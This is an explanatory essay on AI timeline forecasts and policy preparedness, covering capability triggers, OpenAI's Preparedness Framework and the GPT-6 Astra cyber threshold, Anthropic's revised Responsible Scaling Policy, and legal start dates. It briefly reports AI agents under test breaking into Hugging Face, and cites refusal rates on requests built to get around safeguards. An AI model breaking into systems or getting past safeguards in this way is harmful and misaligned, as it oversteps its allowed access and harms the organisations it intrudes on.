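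Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations RAND recommends will not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. These policies are robust across timelines in the sense that early arrival doesn't make them harmful, but a testing body that opens in 2030 would not help a government facing AGI in 2028.

People often defend early preparation by arguing that preparing too late could do much more harm than preparing too early. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be a disaster. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only trained staff and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, and both would have been useful anyway.

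Sarma and colleagues also give objections to this argument. Money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct open models and hold back AI tools for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any precaution.

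Their answer is to look for actions that are useful under every scenario, but this doesn't completely settle the argument. For security, they accept that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing system too early. This is reasonable, because a testing system is cheap enough that even a small chance of early arrival can justify building one. A rule that stopped companies from releasing new models would cost much more, so a small chance might not justify it. A government therefore has to compare the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late for each policy.

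### Triggers in practice

A government or company can also prepare a response and carry it out only after a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance. This avoids having to forecast a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

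The first trigger may be close. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that horizon kept doubling every 89 to 196 days, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, between October 2026 and July 2027. But those dates are for tasks that the AI completes half the time. An official who required 80% success, or success on messy projects inside real companies, would expect to wait longer. So people who had agreed on the trigger might still disagree about whether it had happened.

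Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should set off responses automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use indicators to inform regular reviews, which makes a trigger more flexible but also easier to ignore.

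Two cases from 2026 give some evidence on what happens to such promises. The first involves OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

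In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach that level. It was also dealing with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

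It restarted the main one on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards, which it warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The trigger led to action without anyone having to predict when AI would become this capable. OpenAI also started before it was certain, which gave it several weeks to prepare. But the Hugging Face break-in makes it impossible to tell how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone. OpenAI also decided for itself both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with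 59% for an earlier model, but the threshold does not define a sufficient refusal rate. According to Axios, the company was also rewriting the framework that August.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards and included a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that no longer contains this promise in its original form. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer pause if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors.

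Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it mostly didn't. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

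Critics saw this as a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, replies that the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitments were firmer than that.

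Anthropic did keep the less burdensome part of its original policy. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for relevant models, and it says it applies safeguards as a precaution when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. That burden was reasonable, but a pause would have let competitors overtake the company, and it removed its promise to pause before its models reached the higher levels. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising. An organisation will probably carry out a planned response if doing so is still in its interest when the time comes. Otherwise, someone else has to be able to enforce the plan, and a law can provide for that while a company's own policy doesn't.

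### Start dates in law

Laws usually take effect on a fixed date rather than when a trigger is met, so they can start too late if AI arrives early. Suppose a state requires AI companies to hire outside auditors from January 2028. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the audits come too late to influence how companies built it. This risk is small on Ord's distribution, which gives only a 10% chance of arrival within three years of early 2026. It is much larger on the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, which gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts will arrive before 2028.

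The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU has postponed the first of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and others will follow in August 2028. They deal mostly with harms that present systems can cause, so the delay means 16 months without that protection no matter when more advanced AI arrives. The delay would matter more if AI became much more capable during those months and companies began using it for many more decisions about people.

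Legislators may have good reasons, unrelated to forecasts, to set a late date. Companies need time to comply, and regulators need time to hire staff and write technical standards. A law could still hedge by combining a date with a trigger. For example, audits could begin in January 2028, or six months after any company reports a model above a stated level of capability, whichever comes first. This would protect the public somewhat better against early arrival and add no burden if AI progressed slowly. But someone would have to judge whether a model had exceeded that level, and Anthropic found that difficult even with full access to its own models.

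### Do officials use AI forecasts?

There is little public evidence that decision-makers use forecasts of AI timelines to choose policies. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows what difference a decision would make. They add that planning based on forecasts rarely develops unless senior officials organise it.

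The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has claimed more influence than this, saying that the institute's forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies and that it has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to invite proposals for better tests. This is evidence of use by a funder, not a government, and it comes from an organisation that depends on people finding its forecasts useful. The chief executive also admitted that forecasting research has had far less effect than hoped.

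Officials can also rely on a timeline without commissioning a forecast. Ord says that when the White House was drafting its controls on exporting AI chips to China, it considered the risk that they would push China to build its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. If AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build that industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. If Ord's account is right, officials assumed early arrival when designing one of the most important AI policies so far, and gave less weight to the later dates at which the policy could backfire.
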